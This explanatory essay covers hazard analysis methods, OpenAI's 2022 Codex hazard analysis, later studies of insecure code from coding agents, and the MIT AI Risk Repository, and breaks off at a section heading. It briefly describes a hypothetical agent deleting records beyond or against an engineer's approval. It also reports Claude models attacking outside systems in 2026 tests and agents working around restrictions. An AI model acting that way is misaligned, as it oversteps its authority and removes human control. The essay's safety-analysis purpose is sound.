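# Hazard analysis of frontier AI models and the limits of alignment reviews

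## What a hazard analysis is and how one is carried out

Hazard analysis is a set procedure for listing, before any harm has happened, the ways a system could cause harm, what would lead to each one and what could prevent it. Engineers developed it for aircraft, weapons, nuclear plants and chemical works. AI developers have borrowed from it since 2022, when OpenAI published a hazard analysis of Codex, its code-writing model. They have since developed their own practice, the alignment review, for frontier models, which are the most capable models of the day. In an alignment review, reviewers examine whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users before it goes into use. Both practices depend on someone listing the right dangers in advance.

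People analyze hazards in advance so that they don't have to learn about them from accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives a reason to start while the design is still on paper. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that once a complex system exists, changing it is so expensive that the people who check it come under pressure not to find anything serious. Her example is a British Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for what might be unsafe in the design. For American plants that handle dangerous chemicals, a federal rule requires employers to finish the analysis before the process starts up. The US Department of Energy reproduces the rule in a handbook, DOE (2004).

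### The vocabulary

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding circumstances are bad enough. In a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anybody dies of it also depends on the wind direction and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses so that they can focus on what they can control.

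The usual reference for the remaining terms is *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard. A cause is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. Severity is how much harm an accident could do, and probability is how likely it is. The department sorts severity into four categories, from negligible (less than $100,000 of damage and no lost day of work) to catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of $10 million or more). Probability ranges from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Risk is the combination of severity and probability, and analysts look it up on a grid. An improbable catastrophe and a frequent negligible accident are both medium risks.

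A control is a measure that removes the hazard or lowers the risk. The department ranks controls by how well they work. The best control is a design in which the hazard cannot arise. The next best are design changes that make the accident less likely or less severe, followed by devices that interrupt it, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard advises against relying on this last group alone where an accident could be critical or catastrophic.

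### Three older methods

A company might use an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, to tidy its customer database. The agent proposes records to delete, an engineer approves the deletions, and the agent carries them out. Analysts have several established methods for finding out what could go wrong in a small system like this, and the methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

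In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the parts of a system and asks how each one can fail. For example, the disk that holds the backups can wear out, or the approval page can crash. The analyst then works out how each failure affects the whole system. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes this approach as inductive. FMEA covers breakage thoroughly, but it may miss a part that works perfectly and does the wrong thing.

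A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst names one unwanted outcome and asks what combination of events would produce it, joining the events with AND and OR. Let the outcome be that customer records disappear for good. That takes a wrong deletion (A) and an unusable backup, and the backup may be unusable because it never ran (B) or because the file is corrupt (C):

outcome = A AND (B OR C)

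The smallest combinations of events that suffice to cause the outcome are A with B, and A with C. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. Analysts typically estimate the probability of the outcome by adding the probabilities of the cut sets, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains. Suppose that in a given month a wrong deletion (A) has a chance of 1 in 100, a missing backup (B) 1 in 50 and a corrupt backup (C) 1 in 100. The sum is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities within each cut set is only valid if the events are independent. If the agent's login also opens the backup store, one mistake can delete both the original data and the backup, and the real probability could approach 1 in 100.

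HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, it began at the British company ICI, where three people met over several months to review the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team takes one section of a plant at a time, notes what the designers intend to happen there, and picks a quantity such as flow or pressure. It then combines that quantity with a fixed set of guide words: none, more, less, reverse, as well as, other than. For example, "reverse" with "flow" means liquid running backward through a pipe. In a University of Idaho textbook's procedure, the team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and judges whether the existing protections are adequate. The guide words work reasonably well for the database too. If the quantity is the number of records deleted, "more" means too many are deleted,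 "none" means an approved deletion never happens, and "other than" means the right number of the wrong records are deleted.

### STPA, worked through on the deletion agent

Leveson and Thomas object to the older methods because a system can fail even when every part of it works. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signaled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 meters above the surface.

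System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step procedure for finding hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. The analyst treats the system as a set of loops in which a person or a machine gives commands and receives feedback, and looks for ways the commands could lead to a hazard. In STPA, these commands are called "control actions", which is unrelated to "control" in the sense of a safeguard.

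The first step is to define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. Say the company wants to avoid two losses, which are permanently losing customer records (L-1) and leaking personal data that it should already have erased (L-2). Each loss has a corresponding hazard. In H-1, the database is missing records that the company still needs, which leads to L-1 if the backup is also bad. In H-2, the database still holds personal data after the legal deadline for erasing it, which leads to L-2 if an intruder gets in. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards and not using the word "unsafe" in the list, since the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

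The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system command which others. The engineer is at the top, the agent in the middle and the database at the bottom. The engineer sends "approve deletion" to the agent, and the agent sends "delete" to the database. Feedback travels up from the database, which returns results to the agent, and from the agent, which sends the engineer a summary of what it proposes to remove. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. Here it shows that the engineer has no direct line to the database, so everything the engineer knows about the deletion comes from the agent proposing it.

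**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon or applied too long. The analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks in what circumstances each of these would matter. For "approve deletion":

| Kind | Circumstances in which it leads to a hazard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The legal deadline for erasing the data has come, and the engineer does not approve | H-2 |
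| Given | The engineer approves a list that includes records the company still needs | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The engineer approves deletion of an old customer table before the agent has finished copying it to the new one | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval stays in force after the agent has worked through the list, and so covers further deletions | H-1 |

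The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. If approval is a single click that releases one fixed list, the analyst marks the row "not applicable". If the click grants permission for the rest of the session, the row may well be the most important in the table. The middle column describes the actual circumstances, even when the engineer is wrong about them. Mistaken beliefs are causes, so they belong to the next step.

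In **step 4**, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. An engineer might approve a list with needed records on it because the agent's summary reads "4,000 inactive accounts" while the query behind it also caught customers with open orders. Or the summary might be accurate, but it was the tenth request of the morning and the engineer did not open it. The analyst also has to consider cases in which the engineer's command was fine but the system did not follow it, because an arrow in an STPA diagram means only that somebody can send a command, not that anyone obeys it. For example, the engineer might approve one list, and the agent might run its query again an hour later and delete the records on a longer list. Or the engineer might refuse, and the agent might delete the records anyway because its login allows it.

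Each scenario suggests a control. The database could block any deletion whose records do not exactly match the list the engineer saw. The engineer could get the count directly from the database. The company could also tell its engineers to read more carefully, but the Department of Defense ranks this kind of measure as the weakest.

### Complete relative to what?

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", and as a classification of commands that seems right. But the circumstances in the middle column of the table may be incomplete, because the analyst based them on a diagram with only one engineer, one agent and one database. Suppose the billing department's software reads the same database every night. Because that software isn't in the diagram, the four steps won't reveal that a correct deletion could stop invoices from going out. STPA has a partial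 check for missing hazards, which is to look for dangerous commands that trace back to no hazard on the list, but the analyst can only find commands that are in the diagram.

Leveson and Thomas define a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and every hazard analysis method inherits the limits of that abstraction. NASA warns that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst judges realistic. Similarly, the consultancy Primatech says that HAZOP's guide words can generate any conceivable deviation, but only from a design intent that the team has fully defined. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. The rest of the assessment depends on this step, because teams rate, test and control only the hazards they have written down.

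### Missed, misrated and untested hazards

A hazard analysis can fail by leaving a hazard off its list. A rental car company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device. Leveson and Thomas report that the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as intended, but its designers had presumably assumed that a parked car would be on land.

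A hazard analysis can produce a long list of actions and still miss a serious hazard. Leveson describes a HAZOP of the carbon dioxide removal unit in a fertilizer plant, carried out by a qualified team with expert facilitators and independent reviewers. It produced 436 actions but missed the requirement that a certain gas supply valve must close when a reactor called the methanator shuts down, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later found the problem from the same design information, with less than half the people and time. This is some evidence for STPA, but it concerns a single plant, Leveson invented the method, and she concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist.

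A misrated hazard is on the list, but its probability or severity is rated too low. The maker of the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787 had considered that a cell might vent, and estimated that this would happen once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would have one case in a century. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. One of the controls was also weaker than it looked. The battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing system, so the valves could not open to clear the smoke.

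An untested hazard is a listed hazard that no test looked for or that the tests used could not have shown. In 2014, a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded while operators were warming it up with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Somebody had once asked whether ethylbenzene would react with the reactor's catalyst pellets, and tests had shown that it would not. The composition of the pellets changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, even after similar incidents without explosions at other Shell sites. Missing records of changes are among the ten frequent gaps in process hazard analyses listed by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) in 2025.

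The three categories can overlap. At Moerdijk, the outdated test led everyone to rate a runaway reaction as impossible, so the hazard was also misrated. Identifying which failure came first is still useful because the remedies differ. Repeating one old experiment might have been enough at Moerdijk, but more testing of the anti-theft device on dry land would not have helped the ferry passengers.

### Why AI models fit these methods badly

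In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe that traditional hazard analysis worked best on systems that behaved mostly deterministically and did not learn or develop new capabilities. AI models do not meet these conditions. Developers do not fully specify what a large language model will be able to do. They train it and then find out, so a HAZOP team has no complete design intent from which to derive deviations. Each new version has somewhat different abilities, so old test results may not apply to it, as with the tests on Shell's original catalyst. The same model may also write software for one customer and answer medical questions for another, so the analyst cannot limit the analysis to a single use and list the circumstances that matter there.

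The US military standard now requires its users to assess hazards from artificial intelligence as part of the ordinary system safety process, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing. OpenAI's Codex analysis adopted the grid of severity and probability, and researchers have since tried STPA on an AI laboratory. Barrett and colleagues also favor STPA, because it covers hazards that can arise even when nothing breaks. Their framework does not address alignment, however, and they leave open whether it could be applied to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

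## OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. When a programmer typed a comment or the first lines of a function, Codex suggested code to go with it. People used it through GitHub's Copilot assistant or through an API, which let other software send requests to the model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for the dangers of releasing such a model. The analysis followed the US military's routine of listing hazards, rating them, proposing controls and then rating them again, but added a step at the start.

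### Testing the model before rating its risks

Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex's capabilities before assessing its risks, an order they admit may seem odd. They argue that ordinary risk assessments implicitly rely on knowing a system's abilities and failure modes, and that for large language models, evaluators must first discover these. They then used the test results to estimate how probable each hazard was.

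The researchers wanted to know how demanding a request Codex could handle. The usual measures of code were little help because they describe the finished program. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through it, and algorithmic complexity describes how its running time grows with the input. A request to sort a list of names is easy because it leaves little to decide, while a request for a payroll system leaves the programmer to work out the modules, what each must do and how they fit together. The researchers therefore graded requests by how abstract they were and by the reasoning they required, for example about variables that depend on each other or processes that run at the same time.

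Codex handled two or three interdependent variables fairly well, but it struggled to relate four or more to the intended output, even when the request was short. It could follow a simple rule such as never dividing by zero, but it failed when the request was more complex and unusual. When it tried to write code for simultaneous processes, it never synchronized them correctly. It worked best on problems that fit into one function or module, and the researchers judged that it could not handle system-level specifications, such as the requirements for an aircraft. It also recommended functions that did not exist. It was good at writing routine machine-learning code, which the researchers thought could help people build AI models faster.

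OpenAI described these results in words, without giving success rates, and a human expert had to interpret and classify the outputs. Changing a single word in the prompt could determine whether the code was correct. OpenAI acknowledged that this made it difficult to be certain what Codex could do, so the probability ratings are uncertain too.

### Hazard sources and losses

The team looked for hazards in six places. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend that people with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law identify hazards together, so that the list covers the concerns of more than one profession.

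| Hazard source | An example from the published list |
|---|---|
| Applications | Codex suggests code with security holes |
| Alignment | Codex suggests code that looks right but does not do what the user intended |
| System design and implementation | The interface makes users overconfident in the model |
| Regulatory and legal oversight | Nobody knows who is liable when a suggestion breaches a software license |
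| Defense and security | None under this heading |
| Economic and environmental impacts | Some programming jobs disappear |

The fifth row is empty because the paper had space to print only the most pressing hazards. Some of what seems to be missing was probably on the full list. For example, no printed entry covers people who use Codex to write cyberattacks, but the proposed controls include a classifier to catch users who ask for one. (This was a sensible precaution, since *Code Red!* (2025), which tested 70 models on harmful programming requests, found that the models still had more trouble with malware than with copyright.) Readers can therefore check what the 2022 analysis included, but can't prove that it left something out.

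The team also wrote its own definitions of loss, because the standard ones did not cover what a language model can do to people. There are four:

- **L1, direct harm:** physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, violations of human rights, denial of important services, or the erosion of democratic structures.
- **L2, incitement, manipulation or radicalization:** the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming others or themselves, or joining an extremist group.
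- **L3, discriminatory harm:** the output contributes to systemic harm against a group, as when a screening tool invisibly marks down some loan applicants.
- **L4, consequential error:** the output leads people or institutions into mistakes that damage someone's quality of life. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count.

The severity categories use the military's four levels without its dollar thresholds. Catastrophic (1) includes death and permanent total disability. Critical (2) includes injuries that put several people in hospital and consequential errors that affect many people. Major (3) covers an injury, or consequential errors that affect a few people, and minor (4) covers harm without long-term effects. The catastrophic category also lists "direct harm" without qualification. A literal reading would put an abusive reply that makes one person suffer in the same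 category as a death. The researchers presumably did not mean this, but two careful analysts could rate the same hazard differently.

### The hazard risk index

The team rated probability on the military's five levels: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). It had too little data to calculate most probabilities, so it relied on descriptions and judgment. Four severities and five probabilities make 20 combinations, and the hazard risk index assigns each combination to one of four decisions.

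| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Frequent** | Stop | Stop | Stop | Review |
| **B Probable** | Stop | Stop | Undesirable | Review |
| **C Occasional** | Stop | Undesirable | Undesirable | Accept |
| **D Remote** | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review | Accept |
| **E Improbable** | Review | Review | Review | Accept |

"Stop" means the risk is unacceptable and the operator must halt operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means upper management decides whether to tolerate the risk. "Review" means the risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it, and "accept" means it is acceptable without review. Six combinations are rated "stop", five "undesirable", six "review" and three "accept".

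Khlaaf and colleagues cite the 2012 military standard, but their grid sorts the combinations in the same way as an example in an older edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*. Their grid is one step stricter than the 2012 grid for three combinations (3A, 2D and 3C). In the older edition's sample figures, remote means a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, occasional means up to 1 in 100, probable means up to 1 in 10, and frequent means anything higher.

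These figures mean little without a unit. The Department of Defense describes each level twice, once for the lifetime of a single item and once for a whole fleet. The published ratings for Codex do not give a unit. Suppose a hazard arises in one of every 2 million suggestions. It is improbable for any one suggestion, but in a service that returns 10 million suggestions a day, it would occur about five times a day. A team could therefore defend rating the same hazard E or A, depending on whether it considers one programmer or everyone who uses the model.

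### Three hazards, before and after controls

Khlaaf and colleagues publish three rows of the assessment as samples.

| Hazard | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems that normally only states can build | 1E: review | Limit the number of requests; limit the generation of nested and helper functions | 3E: review |
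| Codex's suggestions encode bias for or against groups of people | 2B: stop | Usage policies; block some suggestions; choose training data carefully; document limitations | 2C: undesirable |
| Given code with bugs, Codex adds more bugs | 2B: stop | Security-analysis tools; targeted training; document limitations | 2C: undesirable |

Someone might give Codex a high-level description of a safety-critical system, such as an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex might successfully write part of it. The team rated the severity 1 because people could die, and the probability E because Codex could not write code beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. The controls improve the rating from 1E to 3E, but both ratings call for management review.

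The rating also improves in a strange way. A limit on requests should lower the probability by making a weapon harder to build, but it would not make a finished weapon less deadly. The probability was already E, the lowest level for a hazard that still exists, so only a lower severity, here injury instead of death, could improve the rating.

Codex might make biased suggestions. If a programmer asks for code that sorts people by gender, Codex might assume there are only two genders, and the finished application would then misgender some of its users. The researchers note that the distribution of the harm matters here as well as its severity and probability, since it could fall mostly on one group. The controls change the decision from stopping operations to letting upper management choose, whereas in the weapons row they leave the decision unchanged.

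In the older standard's sample figures, a problem rated C is roughly ten times rarer than one rated B. Blocking certain words and choosing better training data might achieve that reduction, but the 2C rating is a forecast, because Khlaaf and colleagues say it is still an open question how much each control lowers the index.

**Bugs that lead to more bugs.** Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this hazard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They told Codex to write correct code but gave it existing code with subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one time too many. Codex then wrote buggy code more often than when the existing code was good. They called this misalignment and not just a lack of skill, because Codex did better after good code and because they assumed that a little further training would enable it to recognize an instruction to write correct code. On this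 view, Codex was continuing the code in the style it was given, although the user wanted correct code.

Chen and colleagues thought that confusion over unfamiliar code was unlikely to be a large factor in how the model responded to the bugs, since its training code came from GitHub, which contains plenty of bad code, and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

### As low as reasonably practicable

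The index shows which risks need attention, but not when a developer has reduced them enough. For that, Khlaaf and colleagues propose a principle from British safety law, that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They describe it as a balance between safety benefits and costs.

British law is stricter than that. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors to presume that the company responsible for a risk will adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. In HSE's deliberately easy examples, spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion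 that could kill 150 people is not. How far the costs may exceed the benefits depends on the size of the risk, and HSE says there is no simple formula.

For Codex, the British test would mean that the developer keeps looking for controls even after a hazard is rated "acceptable with review". If a cheap measure would make it harder to misuse the model for weapons, the developer should presumably adopt it even though the rating stays the same. Khlaaf and colleagues lean this way on one point, suggesting that strict limits on use may be the primary safeguard until developers are highly confident they have dealt with all potential hazards, even if this holds back harmless applications. They do not rank the controls, however, because costs and model capabilities differ between systems.

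"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" lists many controls that developers could apply immediately. Some are warnings and instructions, which are the weakest kind under the military standard. Others change the product, for example by checking suggestions with security tools before the programmer sees them, or by adding a short delay between suggestions to give people time to read. The long-term proposals include changes to the model itself, such as making its output follow the grammar of a programming language.

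### How much rests on "narrow tasks"

The weapons row shows how a hazard analysis can go out of date even if it lists every hazard. Its probability rating of E depends on a single premise, that Codex could handle only narrow tasks. If that premise fails and the probability rises to remote, the hazard becomes 1D, and upper management must decide whether to accept it. If the probability rises to occasional, the hazard becomes 1C, and operations must stop. The hazard, its causes and its severity are the same in all three cases, so checking that the list is complete would not reveal the problem.

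A more capable model does not automatically warrant a probability rating of C instead of E. Building a missile also takes materials, engines, test sites and someone who intends to build one, and these requirements may keep the probability low however well the model writes code. But the published row justifies the E only by the model's limits, so keeping the E for a more capable model would require this separate argument.

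Other ratings may have the same weakness, because the team used its capability tests to estimate hazard probabilities in general. If those tests go out of date, many ratings can become wrong at once.

The researchers wrote that the weapons risk might grow as the model advanced, and in the row itself they called for continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities. For equipment already in service, the Department of Defense similarly requires someone with the proper authority to formally accept the new risk when experience shows that a known hazard is riskier than people thought. Both safeguards work only if somebody repeats the assessment, and nobody did that at the Moerdijk chemical plant.

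### Insecure code and over-trust, four years later

OpenAI's analysis listed insecure code as a hazard, and the evidence for it was strong from the start. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) summarizes a study by Pearce and colleagues, which found that roughly 40% of Copilot's early suggestions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. Programmers have since moved from suggestion tools to coding agents. These agents explore a project, edit its files, run commands and test the result, but they still write a lot of insecure code.

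Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real security holes for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Six leading models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that worked and was secure for only 25.1% of the tasks.

These percentages don't carry over to everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues chose places where a serious mistake had already happened and, for most of the collection, favored the harder cases. The percentages also don't show that people would do better, since benchmarks of this kind usually have no matching code by human programmers, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes. Researchers disagree about whether newer models write more secure code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites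 a finding that newer and larger models were no more secure, while Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues say in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) that newer generations produce fewer vulnerabilities.

Sun and colleagues also ran, in effect, a modern test of the third row, in which bugs lead to more bugs. They removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a dangerous mistake in handling memory, and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. All five models did worse when it was insecure. The share of solutions that avoided the old mistake fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%.

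The effect was much smaller when the agents could ignore the surrounding code. In a second experiment, they wrote a new web application alongside unrelated ones. Insecure surrounding applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no surrounding applications.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues had to infer that Codex could do better. Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A request to look for bugs is a hint, so the reviews do not prove that the agents noticed the problem while writing, but they suggest that missing knowledge is not the main cause of the vulnerabilities.

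The 2022 team was therefore right to list this hazard and rate it as a reason to stop. The improved rating after controls is harder to defend. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but did not close it. Security-analysis tools, another of the 2022 controls, are also limited because, according to Wu and colleagues, they match patterns in the code and do not observe what it does when it runs. The trigger has also changed. In the 2022 row, a programmer enters a prompt containing a bug, but an agent can find the bad example by itself in a file that the programmer never opened.

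Khlaaf and colleagues also listed the hazard that programmers would over-trust the model and miss things they would otherwise have caught, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel". In a user study by Perry and colleagues, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes, participants with AI help wrote significantly less secure code but were more inclined to think it safe. A user study by Sandoval and colleagues partly conflicts with this one, as *Not All Agents Are Equal* points out, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

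The growth of coding agents since 2022 matters more than that dispute. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents at work every day, and Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. They consider it largely infeasible for people to review that much code. The 2022 controls for over-trust included highlighting the model's code and slowing its output to encourage reading. Both depend on programmers looking at each suggestion, but many now check only whether the finished software works.

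### Ratings and controls that expired

The limits OpenAI found in 2022 no longer hold. Codex did best with a single function or module, while coding agents now complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In the largest tasks that Wu and colleagues set, an agent must rebuild part or all of a project's source code, on average about 4,100 lines in 14 files, to fit a written specification. Agents complete fewer of these tasks than of the smaller ones, but the large tasks are well beyond anything the 2022 team thought Codex could do. Some of the tasks are in C and C++, languages outside Codex's main training.

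None of this shows that an agent could write weapon or aircraft software to the standard those systems need, and the security results are a reason to doubt it. But the published reason for the E rating no longer holds. An analyst who copied the rating into a review of a 2026 agent would misrate the hazard or, at best, give a correct rating without an argument to support it.

The controls in that row are even more outdated. In 2022 Codex only occasionally wrote helper functions, small pieces of code that support a larger one, so limiting them would have inconvenienced users little. An agent could hardly build a large program under such a limit. Strict limits on requests would also be more disruptive, since an agent may need hundreds of steps for one task (Wu and colleagues allowed up to 500 in their tests). Both controls have become more burdensome as the capability they were supposed to contain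 has grown. A developer who applied the British test today might well reject both as grossly disproportionate, and would then need other controls for a risk that may have grown.

The team's 2B rating for biased suggestions is difficult to judge in hindsight because the 2026 benchmarks measured security and correctness, not bias.

### A model that only returned text

The analysis was based on an API that sends Codex's output to users, and this shaped its definitions of loss. In all four, "information created by or provided via the API" causes or contributes to the harm. Usually somebody has to read, believe or use the information before harm occurs. The researchers considered one exception, in which a model that helps to control a physical system damages it.

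An agent can cause a loss without persuading or misinforming anyone. It can delete a customer database by running a command, or attack an outside computer system, as Claude models did during tests in 2026. The published alignment hazards are about bad code, such as suggestions that only appear to work. They do not include unapproved commands or agents working around a restriction to finish a task.

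The attacker can also be someone other than the user. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to detect users who wrote prompts to get around the model's intended use. But an agent also reads files and web pages by other people, any of which may contain something harmful. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant vulnerable code for agents to copy, although they did not test this. By 2024, attacks on the models themselves had become one of three main categories of risk in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues). Another category includes feedback loops, in which insecure code from today's models ends up in the training data of later ones.

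Some of these hazards may be in the unpublished part of the 2022 list, and Codex as OpenAI analyzed it could not run commands, so it would be unfair to say the analysis missed them all. They become missed hazards when a developer reuses a list written for a model that suggests code to assess a model that acts, just as the anti-theft device on the rental cars became a hazard when somebody drove onto a ferry.

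The military standard that the team cited has a tool for assessing this change, but the published analysis did not use it. According to the Department of Defense, severity and probability are not enough to assess software risk, because the chance that a given function will fail is very hard to determine and cannot be calculated from past data. Analysts should also consider how much control the software has over equipment that could cause harm. The standard rates this control on a five-level scale, from software that acts with no possibility of human intervention to software with no effect on safety.

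The standard was written for hardware, but its scale suits a database or a computer network almost as well. A model that only offers code to a programmer would be near the bottom, at the level for software that informs a person's decisions. An agent that runs its own commands could be at the top. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, the lower of these levels requires an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests. The top level also requires an analysis of the detailed design and the code. Nobody knows how to do the code analysis in full for a large language model, because its behavior comes from training rather than from lines a programmer wrote.

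## The MIT AI Risk Repository and other lists of AI risks

OpenAI's team wrote its own list of hazards for Codex in 2022. A team starting today can begin with other people's lists, and the largest collection of these is the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from documents in which other people had classified the risks of AI, then sorted them. They did not examine any AI systems. The first version held 777 risks from 43 documents, and the current one holds 1,725 from 74. They count any possible "unfortunate occurrence" connected with AI as a risk, so the database mixes causes, hazards and losses.

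A collection of this size may protect well against missed hazards, but that depends on where its entries came from and whether the original lists were compiled independently.

### Collecting the documents

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched a large database of academic papers and seven preprint servers, which host papers posted before peer review. They wanted documents whose main purpose was to classify AI risks across several industries and places. They excluded documents about one industry, one kind of risk or one product, and anything not in English. A thorough list of the ways medical AI can fail would not qualify, for example. The researchers advise people with such a narrow interest to consult specialized lists.

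To save time, the team used software that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising papers to the front of the queue. They planned to stop when several conditions were met, including that four papers they already knew to be essential had appeared. Only three did. The fourth was several thousand places down the queue, which the team attributed to a bug. With a different ranking model, it appeared within the first two papers. The team noticed the gap only because they knew some of the essential papers in advance, and nobody has a complete list of AI risks that could be used to check for missing ones.

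The researchers then followed citations to and from the documents they had found, and asked the documents' authors to suggest others. They still add documents about twice a year. Version 4, announced in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (December 2025), added nine documents and about 200 risks.

Five people copied out the risks, staying as close as possible to the original wording. Only one person worked on each document, and usually one person decided how to categorize each risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that doing this work twice would have reduced errors, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

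### Two ways to sort the same risks

The team started with an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the risks with it, changed it wherever risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. The team ended up with two taxonomies because some documents sorted risks by cause and others by the kind of harm.

The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It asks three questions about each risk.

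| Question | One answer | The opposite answer | Both, neither or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | An AI system: 42% | People: 38% | 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes: 35% | No: 35% | 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | 25% |

"Intended" here means that the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so the word can apply to software. "Deployment" begins when end users have the product, not just developers. If the database agent described earlier misreads its task and deletes the records of customers with open orders, the cause is an AI system, the outcome is unintended and the timing is after deployment. That combination accounts for 14% of all the risks. The most common combination, at 18%, is deliberate harm by a person using a deployed system.

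Under 2% of the risks are harms that an AI system causes in pursuit of a goal before deployment. The attacks by Claude models on outside computer systems during tests in 2026 would probably belong in this group. Some of the risks with unclear timing may also cover such cases, but Slattery and colleagues had already warned that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats from development.

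The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, which the team divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | A subdomain, for example | Share of risks, first version | Share of risks, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals or values | 24% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Inequality grows and jobs get worse | 18% | 19% |
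| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 14% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | The system works less well for some groups | 16% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | The system leaks sensitive information | 14% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | Users rely on the system too much | 8% | 7% |
| Misinformation | The system gives false information | 7% | 5% |

The team sorted 1,506 of the current 1,725 risks (87%) into this taxonomy. The percentage for each kind of risk measures how often authors name it. The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, so an analyst can use it to look for missed hazards but not to show that anyone has misrated one.

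### Lists made for other purposes

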